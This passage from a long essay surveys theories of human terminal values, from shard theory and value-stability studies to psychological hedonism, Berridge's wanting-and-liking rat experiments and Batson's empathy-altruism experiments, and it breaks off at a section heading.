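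### Shards

Shard theory offers a mechanism that would make values depend on context. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022. They define values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked. In their theory, reinforcement creates these influences, which they call shards.

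Suppose a man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke or of going to see his friend. After many such occasions, he has a friendship shard, which pushes him towards plans involving his friends. It is strongest in situations like those in which it formed, so it may affect him strongly on a Friday evening and hardly at all while he is filling in a tax return. When several shards are active, each pushes him towards a certain kind of plan, and his decision depends on which shards are active and how strongly.

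On this theory, a person's weights change with the situation, so there is no fixed set for an observer to find. But the theory doesn't imply that all wants are instrumental. The reward that trained the man's friendship shard need not be what he wants, and he may want his friends' company for its own sake whenever he thinks of it. His wish would then fail the test of holding across contexts only because he doesn't always think of it, which is true of any standing desire.

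*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but conditioning is only one kind of learning. People can also direct their attention to suit a goal. For example, a man on a diet may start to reach for juice, remember his plan and take water instead. He made the plan in one situation and applied it in another, so his behaviour depends less on context. People also learn much of what they care about from what others say and do, without first being rewarded themselves. A dog with all the experiences of a human child would still not develop human values, so the structure of the brain must matter more than the theory suggests.

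The same article points out that people's conditioned urges often override their plans, which is why some people need to diet. So shard theory may describe people well when they act on impulse, but less well when they carry out a plan they made last month.

### Evidence that values last

Psychologists have followed people for years to see whether their values change. They usually use questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides values into ten broad types, including security, achievement and benevolence. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) studied 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. They found strong rank-order stability, meaning that people who cared more than others about a type of value at the start usually still did at the end.

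Researchers measure this kind of stability by correlating people's scores at two times. If the correlation is 0.7, for example, someone who cares about security more than 84% of people do the first time will, on average, care about it more than roughly 76% do the second time. Some of that drop would come from errors in the questionnaire rather than a change in the person. But a high correlation doesn't rule out change, because everyone could come to care more about security as they age while their ranking stayed the same.

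Schwartz's questionnaires ask about broad aims that people have had all their lives to think about, so it isn't surprising that the answers are steadier than choices between noise and cents. But this evidence is limited because it relies on what people say about themselves. A man who has always thought of himself as generous may tick the same box every year and give nothing away. We would expect stable answers from him whether he had a stable value or only a stable self-image.

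Kaj Sotala thinks people's values can stay the same while their opinions change. In Sotala's view, political opinions, including the answers about journalists, are strategies that a deeper learning process uses to pursue those values. Changing the order of the questions changed the information people had in mind when they picked a strategy, but not their underlying values. Sotala thinks these deeper values are underdetermined too, but not in a way that a survey about journalists would reveal.

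This could explain why small changes in wording change people's opinions but seldom their lives. Someone may change her mind about foreign reporters twice in an afternoon without caring any less about her children or her reputation. But no survey could count against this explanation if we credit people who switch opinions with whatever deeper value would make both opinions sensible. To test it, a researcher would have to name the value first. For example, if people's opinion about foreign reporters comes from wanting to be fair, then reminding them that the other country has similar rules should change their answers, and reminding them of what their friends think should not.

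Researchers don't know how far these laboratory effects carry over to what people care about most. The effects are largest on matters where people had no settled view, and in the choice blindness studies people were better at noticing changes to opinions they held strongly. But experimenters can't ethically test people's strongest values in the same way, for example by offering someone money to stop loving her sister or secretly reversing her answer about whether her son should live. The best evidence about those values therefore comes from what happens to people over their lives.

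### Change over a lifetime

Nora Ammann (2023), who studies how AI might affect people's values, argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable. They can change in at least three ways. A meat-eater who becomes convinced that animals matter morally replaces one value with another. Someone who has always valued courage may come to value compassion as well. Someone who thought honesty meant not telling lies may decide that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

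Ammann counts a change in values as real only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might decide that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep people safe. If either was possible, her adult values were not already inside her as a child. Ammann's main argument is that this must happen often, because nobody is born with a picture of everything they will ever meet. When people face something quite new to them, they have no existing attitude toward it and have to form one.

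The argument is convincing about attitudes, but it doesn't by itself show the same about terminal values. A person might be able to judge something new by an old standard, as a cook who has never seen a mango can still taste whether it is sweet. Ammann's examples of deeper change are more telling. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change what people care about in ways they can't foresee. Another philosopher, Agnes Callard, describes people who work to acquire a value before they can fully appreciate it, like someone who listens to difficult music hoping to come to love it.

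One commenter on Ammann's series replied that our terminal values are the ones we don't want to change, and that whatever does change was only instrumental. On this view, the music lover always valued enjoyment and has found a new source of it. Ammann answers that any change can be explained by a deeper value that stayed fixed. A person may value a yellow box for the chocolates in it, the chocolates because they are tasty food, and tasty food for the pleasure it gives. If we can add another layer whenever we need one, the claim that terminal values never change fits every possible life and so predicts nothing.

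The reply is unfalsifiable if a terminal value is by definition one that never changes, but it can be made testable. An instrumental want depends on a belief about what the thing leads to, so it should fade when the belief does, and the person should accept a substitute that works as well. By this test, wanting the yellow box is instrumental, since nobody wants it once the chocolates are gone. A new father's love for his daughter isn't instrumental, even though he didn't love her before she was born, because he wouldn't exchange her for a hobby that made him just as happy.

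It is sensible to conclude that people can acquire new terminal values. A defender of fixed values could say that a man who comes to love his child had always valued loving any child he might have. But we could describe any change that way, including a conversion or a brain injury, by listing what the person would come to want in each circumstance. Such a list may accurately describe how his wants would change without being one of his values.

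Another commenter suggested that Ammann could settle the question by polling people at different ages. Polls could measure how much people's stated values change, as the studies of Schwartz's values already do. But to learn whether a value that changed had been an end or a means, pollsters would also have to ask what people would do if it no longer led to anything else.

### Goals that came first

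Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the line between ends and means is real, and draws a comparison with genes. Plants hardly ever lose the genes for chlorophyll, because those genes came early, many later genes came to depend on them, and replacing them now would break too much. We could call them "terminal", since plants keep them and other genes have evolved in ways that help to pass them on, and this would yield some correct predictions. But natural selection acts on them in the same way as on any other genes.

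Ngo thinks human goals develop in the same way. A child starts with a few goals and finds strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals themselves, which lead to further strategies. For instance, a girl might study hard to please her parents, come to care about mathematics, and eventually neglect her parents to work on a proof. On this account, we can say which goals have power over others, and which would be easiest to replace, without dividing them into terminal and non-terminal goals.

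The comparison explains how a means can gradually become an end, which is puzzling if ends and means are strictly separate. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport similarly observed that motives can outlive their original purpose, as when a retired sailor longs for the sea. But people who replied to Ngo pointed out that many strategies never become ends in themselves. Many people work at a job for thirty years and would still quit if they won the lottery. People also fall in love with some activities the first time they try them, even though those activities served no earlier goal.

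Another reply to Ngo was that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs, as when someone eats spinach just because she thinks it is healthy. Genes have no beliefs, so the comparison leaves out what separates means from ends in a person. Ngo may still be right that the difference is one of degree. The mathematician might lose some interest if her parents had never cared about her marks, though much less than she would have lost at ten.

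### Old values in the way people divide up their options

A value can also leave traces after a person has given it up. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) describes Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy is wrong, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. She also still thinks of each day as starting at sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha has not entirely stopped valuing her old way of life, because some of it survives in how she divides up her options.

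This matters because the way people divide their options affects what they choose, even if their aims stay the same. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He considers only whether to get single or double panes, though a visible coating makes far more difference to birds. Suppose that over some period a single-pane window kills 4 birds if it is coated and 16 if it isn't, while a double-pane window kills 3 if it is coated and 15 if it isn't. If the shop stocks equal numbers of all four kinds, single panes kill an average of 10 birds and double panes an average of 9, so Hamza picks double panes and leaves the coating to chance. If he had considered only the coating, he would have picked coated windows, which kill an average of 3.5.

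Aronowitz thinks that if Hamza keeps overlooking what matters to birds, he is ambivalent about them, and that he could resolve this by changing either his habits of thought or his stated values. The more obvious reading is that he cares about birds and has made a mistake. Someone else might first pick up a bird-loving brother's way of dividing up the world and only later come to care about birds.

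Psychologists have good evidence that people divide up the world in ways their current aims don't explain. In one study, French speakers watching a video tended to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers did not, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. But Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has tested whether the way a person now divides up options reflects their past values. The argument is that people store such divisions in long-term memory, which updates slowly, so old values probably persist there.

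Even if they do, probably not every trace of a value is itself a value. Most people plan by the week because everyone around them does, not because they care about the number seven. Masha's question about lunch might be a habit of the same kind. We could learn more from how she reacts when the division breaks down. If someone serves her a cheeseburger and she eats it without a thought, she has probably kept only the question. If she feels a loss that doesn't depend on what her parents would say, part of her old way of life may still matter to her for its own sake.

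## What would have to be true for pleasure, or any single thing, to be our terminal value?

If Masha feels a pang over the cheeseburger, a hedonist would explain it by saying that she has only ever wanted to feel good and avoid feeling bad, and that keeping the old rules was once a way of doing both.

Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain, and want everything else as a means to these. It is a claim about what people want, whereas ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure is worth having. Hedonists use "pleasure" and "pain" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts contentment, relief and Schadenfreude as pleasure, and boredom and unease as pain.

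For pleasure to be the human terminal value, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Pleasure is one quantity, so that it makes sense to want more of it.
2. People aim at pleasure, and it does not merely shape what they aim at.
3. Every other motive depends on the wish for pleasure and would disappear without it.
4. This holds for every subsystem, including habits and emotional reactions.
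5. If a person thinks it over and denies that pleasure is all she wants, her denial does not count.

Evidence for one of these may have little bearing on the others. A man who books a massage is aiming at pleasure, but we can't infer from that why he phones his mother.

A popular argument for hedonism does not address most of this list. Its proponents reason that people sometimes act for pleasure and that we can explain every other action the same way, so we should prefer the single explanation. A soldier who dies for his comrades, for example, might have wanted half a second of pride in his own heroism. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we could just as easily explain everything people do by a wish to survive or to improve themselves. Being able to explain the soldier's death by pleasure is therefore no reason to believe that explanation.

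### One quantity or several

The pleasure of a hot bath feels nothing like the pleasure of a rival's embarrassment. A hedonist can accept this as long as people can compare the two. In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers (2023) reports that scientists who study feelings increasingly agree that all feelings have a positive or negative valence, and that people use valence to compare options when they decide intuitively. For example, someone who wants honey from a hive can weigh the pain of the stings against the pleasure of eating the honey.

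Carruthers adds that the brain handles pleasant and unpleasant feelings in largely separate networks, so they do not lie on a single line with a neutral point in the middle. Positive valence mostly involves the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, while negative valence involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. The two could still be comparable, as the height of a tower is comparable with the depth of its foundations. But a hedonist can speak of net pleasure only if the brain weighs the two against each other in a fairly stable way, and the evidence for such a common scale is mixed.

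The pleasure that guides choices may not always be something people feel. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers cites evidence that the gut sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat that never become conscious, and he counts these as unconscious pleasure. If such a signal makes a woman reach for another biscuit, a hedonist who says she did it for pleasure can't mean that she was seeking a pleasant feeling.

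Hedonists also can't define pleasure as whatever experience a person wants to have or continue. That would make their claim nearly true by definition, and it doesn't fit all pleasures. Carruthers gives the example of finishing a tedious job. Someone who has just completed her tax return may be delighted, but she doesn't want to keep completing it or start another.

### Aiming at pleasure and being trained by it

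Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1780 that pain and pleasure govern mankind. Justin Garson points out in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) that Bentham could have meant two things. One is that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. Garson calls this inferential hedonism because, on this view, people infer what to want from what they expect to enjoy. The other is that people want many things for their own sake, but these wants last only if the brain associates them with pleasure. Garson calls this reinforcement hedonism.

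Reinforcement hedonism allows for wants that a person never satisfies, because imagining something can be pleasant too. A monk may want sex all his life, and on this theory his desire lasts because he enjoys thinking about it. Someone may even want revenge while knowing that taking it would bring no satisfaction.

Of inferential and reinforcement hedonism, only the first makes pleasure the terminal value, but evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. Suppose a woman volunteers at a homeless shelter, finds every shift miserable and leaves after three months. If inferential hedonism is true, she was there to enjoy herself and found out that the shelter was a poor means to enjoyment. If reinforcement hedonism is true, she wanted to help homeless people for their own sake, and the misery gradually weakened that desire until she quit. Both theories predict that she will leave,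 so her leaving doesn't show that she was there for enjoyment. Much of what we know about other people's motives comes from seeing how their behaviour changes after good and bad experiences, and the two theories predict the same changes.

To tell them apart, we could change what she believes without changing what she has experienced. Suppose a friend convinces her before her first shift that she won't enjoy any of it. If enjoyment was her aim, she should cancel immediately. If she wants to help, she should still go, and lose interest only as the bad shifts add up. (The test isn't perfect, because the news might also spoil the pleasure she gets from imagining the work.)

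Garson's scientific support for reinforcement hedonism comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one version of Dickinson's experiment, a rat drinks sugar water and the experimenter makes it sick a few hours later. The next time, the rat still goes for the sugar water. It feels ill only when it tastes the drink, and then it quickly stops wanting the drink. Dickinson concludes that the function of pleasure and pain is to keep an animal's goals in line with its body's needs. On this interpretation, the rat's goal was sugar water, and nausea made the rat want it less. But Garson concedes Sripada's point that an inferential hedonist can also explain the result. The rat may have wanted pleasure and discovered that sugar water no longer provided it.

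Garson therefore relies on a separate argument against inferential hedonism, from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Evolution could have led parents to look after their children by giving them either a direct desire for their children to do well, or a desire for their own pleasure and a belief that childcare would provide it. The hedonistic design has more parts, so more can go wrong. For example, a hedonistic father who came to believe that his baby would never bring him pleasure would have no reason left to feed it.

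Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so deeply built in that no evidence could shift it. Garson answered that a parent would still need to develop the belief, and a mutation could prevent that. This is only a weak reason to expect some direct concern for children, because evolution often produces designs with unnecessary parts.

Reinforcement hedonism is also unproven. Garson gives no argument that pleasure alone sustains wants, and says the theory would face a serious problem if some event in the brain separately caused pleasure and strengthened wants. Dopamine is an obvious candidate for such a common cause.

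### Wanting and liking in rats

Many researchers used to think that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and his colleagues have argued instead that it produces wanting, the pull towards a thing, and that liking, the enjoyment of it, depends on other brain chemicals. To measure liking, they run a liquid into a rat's mouth through a small tube, film the rat's reactions and study them in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when the liquid is sweet, and gape and rub their chins when it is bitter.

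In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy the dopamine fibres running to the front of rats' brains. Of the 28 rats they treated, 12 ate nothing on their own during the 17-day experiment, despite having food in their cages, and the researchers kept them alive by tube feeding. On average, these 12 rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in one target area, the neostriatum, and 74% in another, the nucleus accumbens. Three of them had lost more than 99% in both.

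These 12 rats showed about as many signs of enjoying sugar as 10 rats with their dopamine intact, and they showed more when the solution was stronger. When a drug made them sick after a taste they had enjoyed, they learned to react to that taste with disgust. Three rats is a small sample for a claim about almost total loss, but the results were similar in all the groups. So an animal that would starve next to a bowl of food can still enjoy food placed in its mouth.

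Wanting can also increase without liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that rats ate eagerly when a current stimulated their lateral hypothalamus, but did not show more signs of enjoying the food. If anything, they showed more disgust.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats could want something they had never liked. (This was Mike Robinson; Berridge's co-author in 1998 was Terry Robinson.) Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would enter their mouths. Another lever signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 rounds of training, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

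One night, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a state they had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no more attracted to the other levers than before. When the researchers later gave them the salt solution, they showed 40 times as many signs of liking it as they ever had. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal.

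The rats' attraction to the lever could not have come from memories of enjoying the salt, because they had none. This counts against any theory that animals want only what has given them pleasure in the past. A LessWrong article, *wanting and liking*, gives the more familiar example of sex drive, which people usually develop before they have had sex and sometimes before they know what it is.

But a hedonist can say that the rats were looking forward to pleasure. More than 80% of them showed signs of liking while the lever was out, before they had tasted any salt while their bodies needed it. Robinson and Berridge think that the rats' brains combined a memory of how the salt tasted with the new need for it. A brain that can do this could also produce an expectation of pleasure. So the experiment shows that wanting does not require past pleasure, but leaves open whether it requires expected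 pleasure.

The human evidence has the same gap. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of their dopamine medication than they need, though they don't much enjoy it and may know that they don't. But Berridge told Garson that there seemed to be no well-documented case of someone strongly wanting something while believing it would bring no pleasure at all. Garson thinks a decisive refutation of inferential hedonism would require such a case.

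### What Schroeder adds

Tim Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, agrees that Berridge's arguments fail on their own, but thinks the neuroscience does refute hedonism when combined with some philosophical principles. These principles probably come from Schroeder's own theory of desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argued that we want something for its own sake when the brain's reward system treats it as a reward, which means letting it drive a certain kind of learning. Pleasure is a different state. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder thinks that to feel pleasure is to sense that one's desires are being satisfied more than before.

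Suppose a father hears that his daughter has passed her exams. On Schroeder's theory, he wants her to do well because his reward system treats her success as a reward, and the news pleases him because something he wants has happened. Berridge's experiments suggest that wanting and liking can each occur without the other, so the father could go on wanting her to succeed even if he could no longer feel pleasure about it. His pleasure also depends on his already wanting something other than pleasure, which makes it hard to see how pleasure could be the only thing he wants.

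The argument depends on the theory of desire, which a hedonist can reject. Something can drive learning without being what a person is after, as the sweetness of diet cola can. Schroeder's account of pleasure is also doubtful. The reviewer calls it arbitrary, and Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, points out that a good mood need not be about anything. Someone can wake up cheerful even though none of her desires is any closer to being fulfilled.

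### What makes a feeling pleasant?

Carruthers contrasts two theories of valence that have very different consequences for hedonism. When a woman enjoys a ripe strawberry, the pleasantness of the taste is, according to imperativism, a command, roughly "more of this!", where "this" refers to her experience. Carruthers defends evaluativism, according to which the pleasantness represents the strawberry as good, much as her vision represents it as red.

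If imperativism is true and feelings lie behind all decisions, then everyone always acts to get certain experiences for themselves, which is a form of hedonism. If evaluativism is true, feelings can guide every decision without being its goal. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), Carruthers uses the example of saving someone's life. A hedonist will say that the rescuer acts because he expects to feel good afterwards, or to feel bad if he does nothing. Carruthers thinks that the pleasant feeling the rescuer gets from imagining the rescue is how it comes to seem good to him, and that he acts because it seems good, not to get the feeling.

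In *Human Motives* (2024), Carruthers claims that the science of feelings can support a new version of hedonism that escapes all earlier objections. He agrees that people compare all their options by how pleasant they seem, and denies only that the pleasantness is what they want. This lets him accept most of the evidence that hedonists rely on.

Carruthers gives several reasons to prefer evaluativism. Neuroscientists find signals of valence mostly outside the brain areas that plan movements and track goals, and those areas are where we might expect to find commands. Theories of learning also don't seem to need commands, since we can describe a change in a value estimate entirely in terms of how good something seemed. Finally, people stare at horrible accidents, but Carruthers says they would automatically look away if their horror were a command to have less of the experience.

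The accident seems to me the weakest of these examples, because a stronger command can override a weaker one, and curiosity may be the stronger command when people stare at a crash. The evidence about brain areas is better, but it relies on the assumption that a command to get more of an experience would resemble a plan to move.

Luca Barlassina, who defends imperativism, offers a counterexample. A crowd cheers a general and a saint for what each has done, and both feel proud. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified, because he thinks a servant of God should be humble. If their pride represents their achievements as good, it is puzzling that only one of them finds it pleasant. Carruthers replies that the saint is reacting both to his achievement, which seems good to him, and to his pride in it, which seems very bad.

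Carruthers's case, which is still disputed, depends partly on a general theory of representation. Roughly, the theory is that a brain state represents something if it carries information about that thing and plays the role it does because it carries that information. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) apply what they consider the best theory of this kind to pleasant and unpleasant states and conclude that these states contain commands. Even if they are right, the command "more of this!" is for more of a particular experience, such as tasting strawberries. Showing that people want pleasure in general, and would accept it from any source, would take a further argument.

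### Habits and second thoughts

Hedonism is least plausible as a claim about every subsystem. Hershberger's chicks kept chasing food that retreated from them, and Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill, though neither behavior was a good way to get pleasure. Emotional reactions can also bypass pleasure and pain. In Carruthers's example, a hiker meets a bear, and her brain's assessment of the danger directly produces an urge to run. The assessment separately makes the fear unpleasant, so the urge doesn't start as an attempt to stop feeling afraid.

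A hedonist can reasonably reply that the theory is about desires, and that reflexes and habits are not desires. But then the hedonist must give up the claim that pleasure motivates everything people do, and an observer who treated all of a person's behaviour as a search for pleasure would sometimes be wrong.

The deliberative system raises a different problem, because people can say on reflection that they want something other than pleasure. Suppose a woman asks for the result of a genetic test, although she expects it to make her miserable and knows no treatment exists. She says she just wants to know the truth. A hedonist has to say she is wrong about her own motives, and that perhaps she asked because not knowing would bother her even more. She could be wrong, given how readily people in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never expressed. But hedonists can misread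 their own motives in the same way, so they can't rely on a feeling that pleasure is what they are really after.

A better test would be to remove the discomfort of not knowing. If a drug made her completely calm about the result and she no longer cared to see it, the hedonist's explanation would gain support. If she still wanted to see it, the hedonist would need another explanation. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would not settle whether her considered opinion should have more authority than her other wants.

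Whether pleasure is the only thing worth having is also a separate question. Katz describes an addict whose craving has driven out every other desire and whose life is miserable. If reasons came only from desires, the addict would have no reason to change. Katz thinks the misery itself is a reason to change, whatever the addict wants, so the discovery that wanting and liking can occur separately does not threaten the value of pleasure.

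Some writers on AI have worried about an argument that treats these questions as one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine* states it: people intrinsically desire only pleasure, a friendly AI should maximise whatever people intrinsically desire, and so it should maximise pleasure. The commenter thinks the argument fails and doubts that anyone makes it. But the discussion also includes a warning that people who give up on pleasure as the target may just choose the next simplest one, such as the brain activity that goes with wanting.

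### Four other candidates

Other theorists have proposed a different single value, or something that could serve as one. The main candidates are relief from suffering, bodily balance (keeping temperature, water and so on near healthy levels), accurate prediction of sensory input, and genetic fitness. The table compares them with pleasure. It leaves out whether a person's considered disagreement counts, because no one has shown for any of them that it doesn't.

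| Candidate | Is it one quantity? | Do people aim at it? | Does every other motive depend on it? | Does every subsystem pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Disputed | Sometimes | Untested | Fails |
| Relief from suffering | Untested | Sometimes | Probably fails | Fails |
| Bodily balance | Only with chosen weights | Rarely | Fails | Fails |
| Accurate prediction | Yes, by definition | Fails | Untested | Untested |
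| Genetic fitness | Yes, for evolution | Fails | Fails | Fails |

**Relief from suffering.** On this view, people eat to stop being hungry and see friends to stop being lonely. Ajantaival claims to care terminally only about suffering. That may be true, but it is hard to extend to everyone. People who have just had a good dinner will still accept a chocolate. A defender can say that the sight of the chocolate causes a small, unpleasant craving, but Carruthers notes that looking forward to something is often pleasant, at least when people expect to get it. If relief were all anyone wanted, a night of dreamless sleep would be as good as the best day of a holiday.

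Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats in the salt experiment approached the lever because it had become attractive in itself, not just because it signalled a way to end their distress. Their evidence is that the rats nibbled the metal and showed signs of liking. Brains handle pleasant and unpleasant feelings in largely separate networks, which also makes it unlikely that all pleasure is relief.

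**Bodily balance.** Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave this idea a precise form in 2014. Each bodily variable has a target, and an animal's "drive" is its overall distance from the targets. An event's reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple version, the drive D is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between each variable and its target. An animal that is 3 units short of salt and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it eats enough salt to close that gap, its drive falls to 4, so the salt brings a reward of 1. Drinking enough water then brings a reward of 4. But if the animal had started with no shortages, the same salt would have raised its drive from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal gives less weight to later outcomes, getting the most reward is equivalent to staying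 as close to its targets as possible over time.

The formula fits some of what happens in the brain. In the rats in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt made dopamine neurons less active when the rats had enough salt. When they were short of it, the taste made dopamine neurons fire even more than sugar had. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a learning model that uses a drive function to capture this interaction between taste and need.

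Even here, animals seem to respond to a stand-in for balance. Older theories held that only reducing a need is rewarding, so they could not explain the effects of putting salt directly into an animal's stomach. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* explains them with a model in which animals use taste to predict how their bodies will change. An animal that responds to a taste need not be aiming at any particular level of salt in its blood.

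Bodily balance does much worse as a theory of everything people want. The formula gives a single number only after someone decides how much thirst is as bad as one degree of fever. It also leaves out the father's hopes about his daughter's exams. One could add a target for her marks, but her marks are not part of his body. A hunger striker deliberately moves further from her bodily targets every day for the sake of something else.

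**Accurate prediction.** The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains work to minimise the mismatch between what they predict and what the senses report. (This mismatch is different from the reward prediction error that dopamine neurons may signal.) A brain can reduce the mismatch by changing its prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. A woman who expects to be warm but feels cold can change her expectation or put on a jumper.

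The best-known objection is that a creature like this should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing would ever surprise it. Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that evolution has led people to expect food and company. The surprise of an event, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the person's brain gave it. If a man's brain gives a day without food a probability of 1%, such a day brings 6.6 bits of surprise and a day with food only about 0.01, so he should leave the dark room when he gets hungry.

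This reply saves the theory, but only by making the expectations explain most of what people do. If a man leaves the room to eat, his brain must have expected food, and if he goes on hunger strike, it must have expected him to keep to his principles. Unless we can find out what a brain expects without looking at what the person does, the theory fits any behaviour. The theory also doesn't give people a new aim. The man leaves because he wants dinner, and he would not be satisfied if someone made his brain expect starvation instead.

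**Genetic fitness.** Evolution has something like a single standard, how well a creature passes on its genes, including the copies in its relatives. But Heylighen argues that animals never combine their evolved stand-ins for fitness into one score. A reaction to pain deals with the present, while a plan to avoid a thorny bush deals with the future, and people decide what to do through something like a discussion among competing concerns. Heylighen doesn't test this claim, and some of the evidence for a common scale in the brain counts against it. Either way, few people treat fitness as an aim, since a man who did would donate to sperm banks as often as he was allowed to.

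Carruthers's theory does not imply that fitness is our aim, even though he thinks the value pleasure represents is ultimately a matter of inclusive fitness. In his view, pleasure does not represent fitness as such, and what a person enjoys just seems good to them. If he is right, a woman who enjoys sex while on the pill may be getting a false impression of what it will do for her genes. Learning this would put her off if fitness were her aim.

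## Do people ever aim at anything besides their own pleasure?

Pleasure is still the most plausible of these candidates, but a single want that doesn't depend on it would refute psychological hedonism. Such a want is hard to establish, because a hedonist can usually suggest a hidden motive. In *Psychological Egoism*, Joshua May (2011) retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly stopped to save some piglets from drowning while he was arguing that everyone is self-interested. His companion thought the rescue refuted him. Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the piglets there.

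That may be true, but it is odd that a man who cares only about his own feelings would be upset by piglets drowning.

### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, turned this thought into an argument against hedonism in 1726. He argued that people get pleasure from eating food but not from swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food. On this view, pleasure comes from getting something one already wanted, so the pleasure can't have been what one wanted. For example, when the home team scores in the last minute of a football match, a fan is overjoyed because she wants the team to win, while a tourist who doesn't care who wins feels very little.

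Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out in 1998 that this argument, which many philosophers had considered decisive, shows only that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating. It doesn't show where the desire comes from. A person may want food because she wants pleasure, and then get that pleasure by eating. Similarly, the fan may have taken up football because she noticed that fans enjoy their Saturdays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hedonists can say the same about esteem, knowledge and revenge.

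Butler also overstated his case. Sugar tastes good even to someone who didn't want anything beforehand, and a person with a headache wants the pain to stop without needing some other desire to explain it. Still, his argument deprives hedonists of their easiest evidence. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, distinguish the claim that people always aim at pleasure from the weaker claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure, which could be true even of someone who never aimed at pleasure.

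### Offering people an easy way out

An observer can tell which of two goals a person is pursuing only when the person can reach one without the other. Batson and Shaw give the example of Suzie, who loves music and is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank. He can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets and she invites John instead, which suggests that she was interested in the concert rather than in Frank.

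Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, spent decades applying this method to kindness. He hypothesised that empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need, makes people want to help that person for the person's own sake. He called this motive altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains that the word causes confusion because researchers use it in many senses. Biologists use it for behaviour that lowers an animal's own fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. Batson's sense concerns only the motive, so a hug that requires no sacrifice can be altruistic.

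The most obvious hedonistic explanation of kindness is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and helping stops it. If so, people should help less when they can leave. In an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, on a screen do a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random moments. (Elaine was an actress on videotape.) She was clearly suffering, and explained that a horse had once thrown her against an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

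Half of the students had agreed to watch only two rounds and could now go. The others would have to watch all ten if they refused. The researchers also varied empathy, by showing each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either much like her own or very different. These were the proportions who offered to take the shocks:

| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
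|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

Most of the students who had little in common with Elaine left when they could, as the hedonistic explanation predicts. Those who felt close to her helped just as readily when they were free to leave as when they were not.

Each of the four groups had only 11 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in helping. But Miho Toi and Batson found a similar pattern in 1982 with a different story, about a student named Carol who had broken both legs and needed lecture notes. Some listeners concentrated on how Carol felt, and others on how the interview presented the information. In each group, some expected to see her in class every week and others never to meet her. Among those who had concentrated on her feelings, 81% helped if they expected to see her and 71% if they did not. Among the others,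 the figure fell from 76% to 33%. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article that presents Batson's side, counts more than half a dozen such experiments and describes their results as consistent.

### Guilt, praise and a better mood

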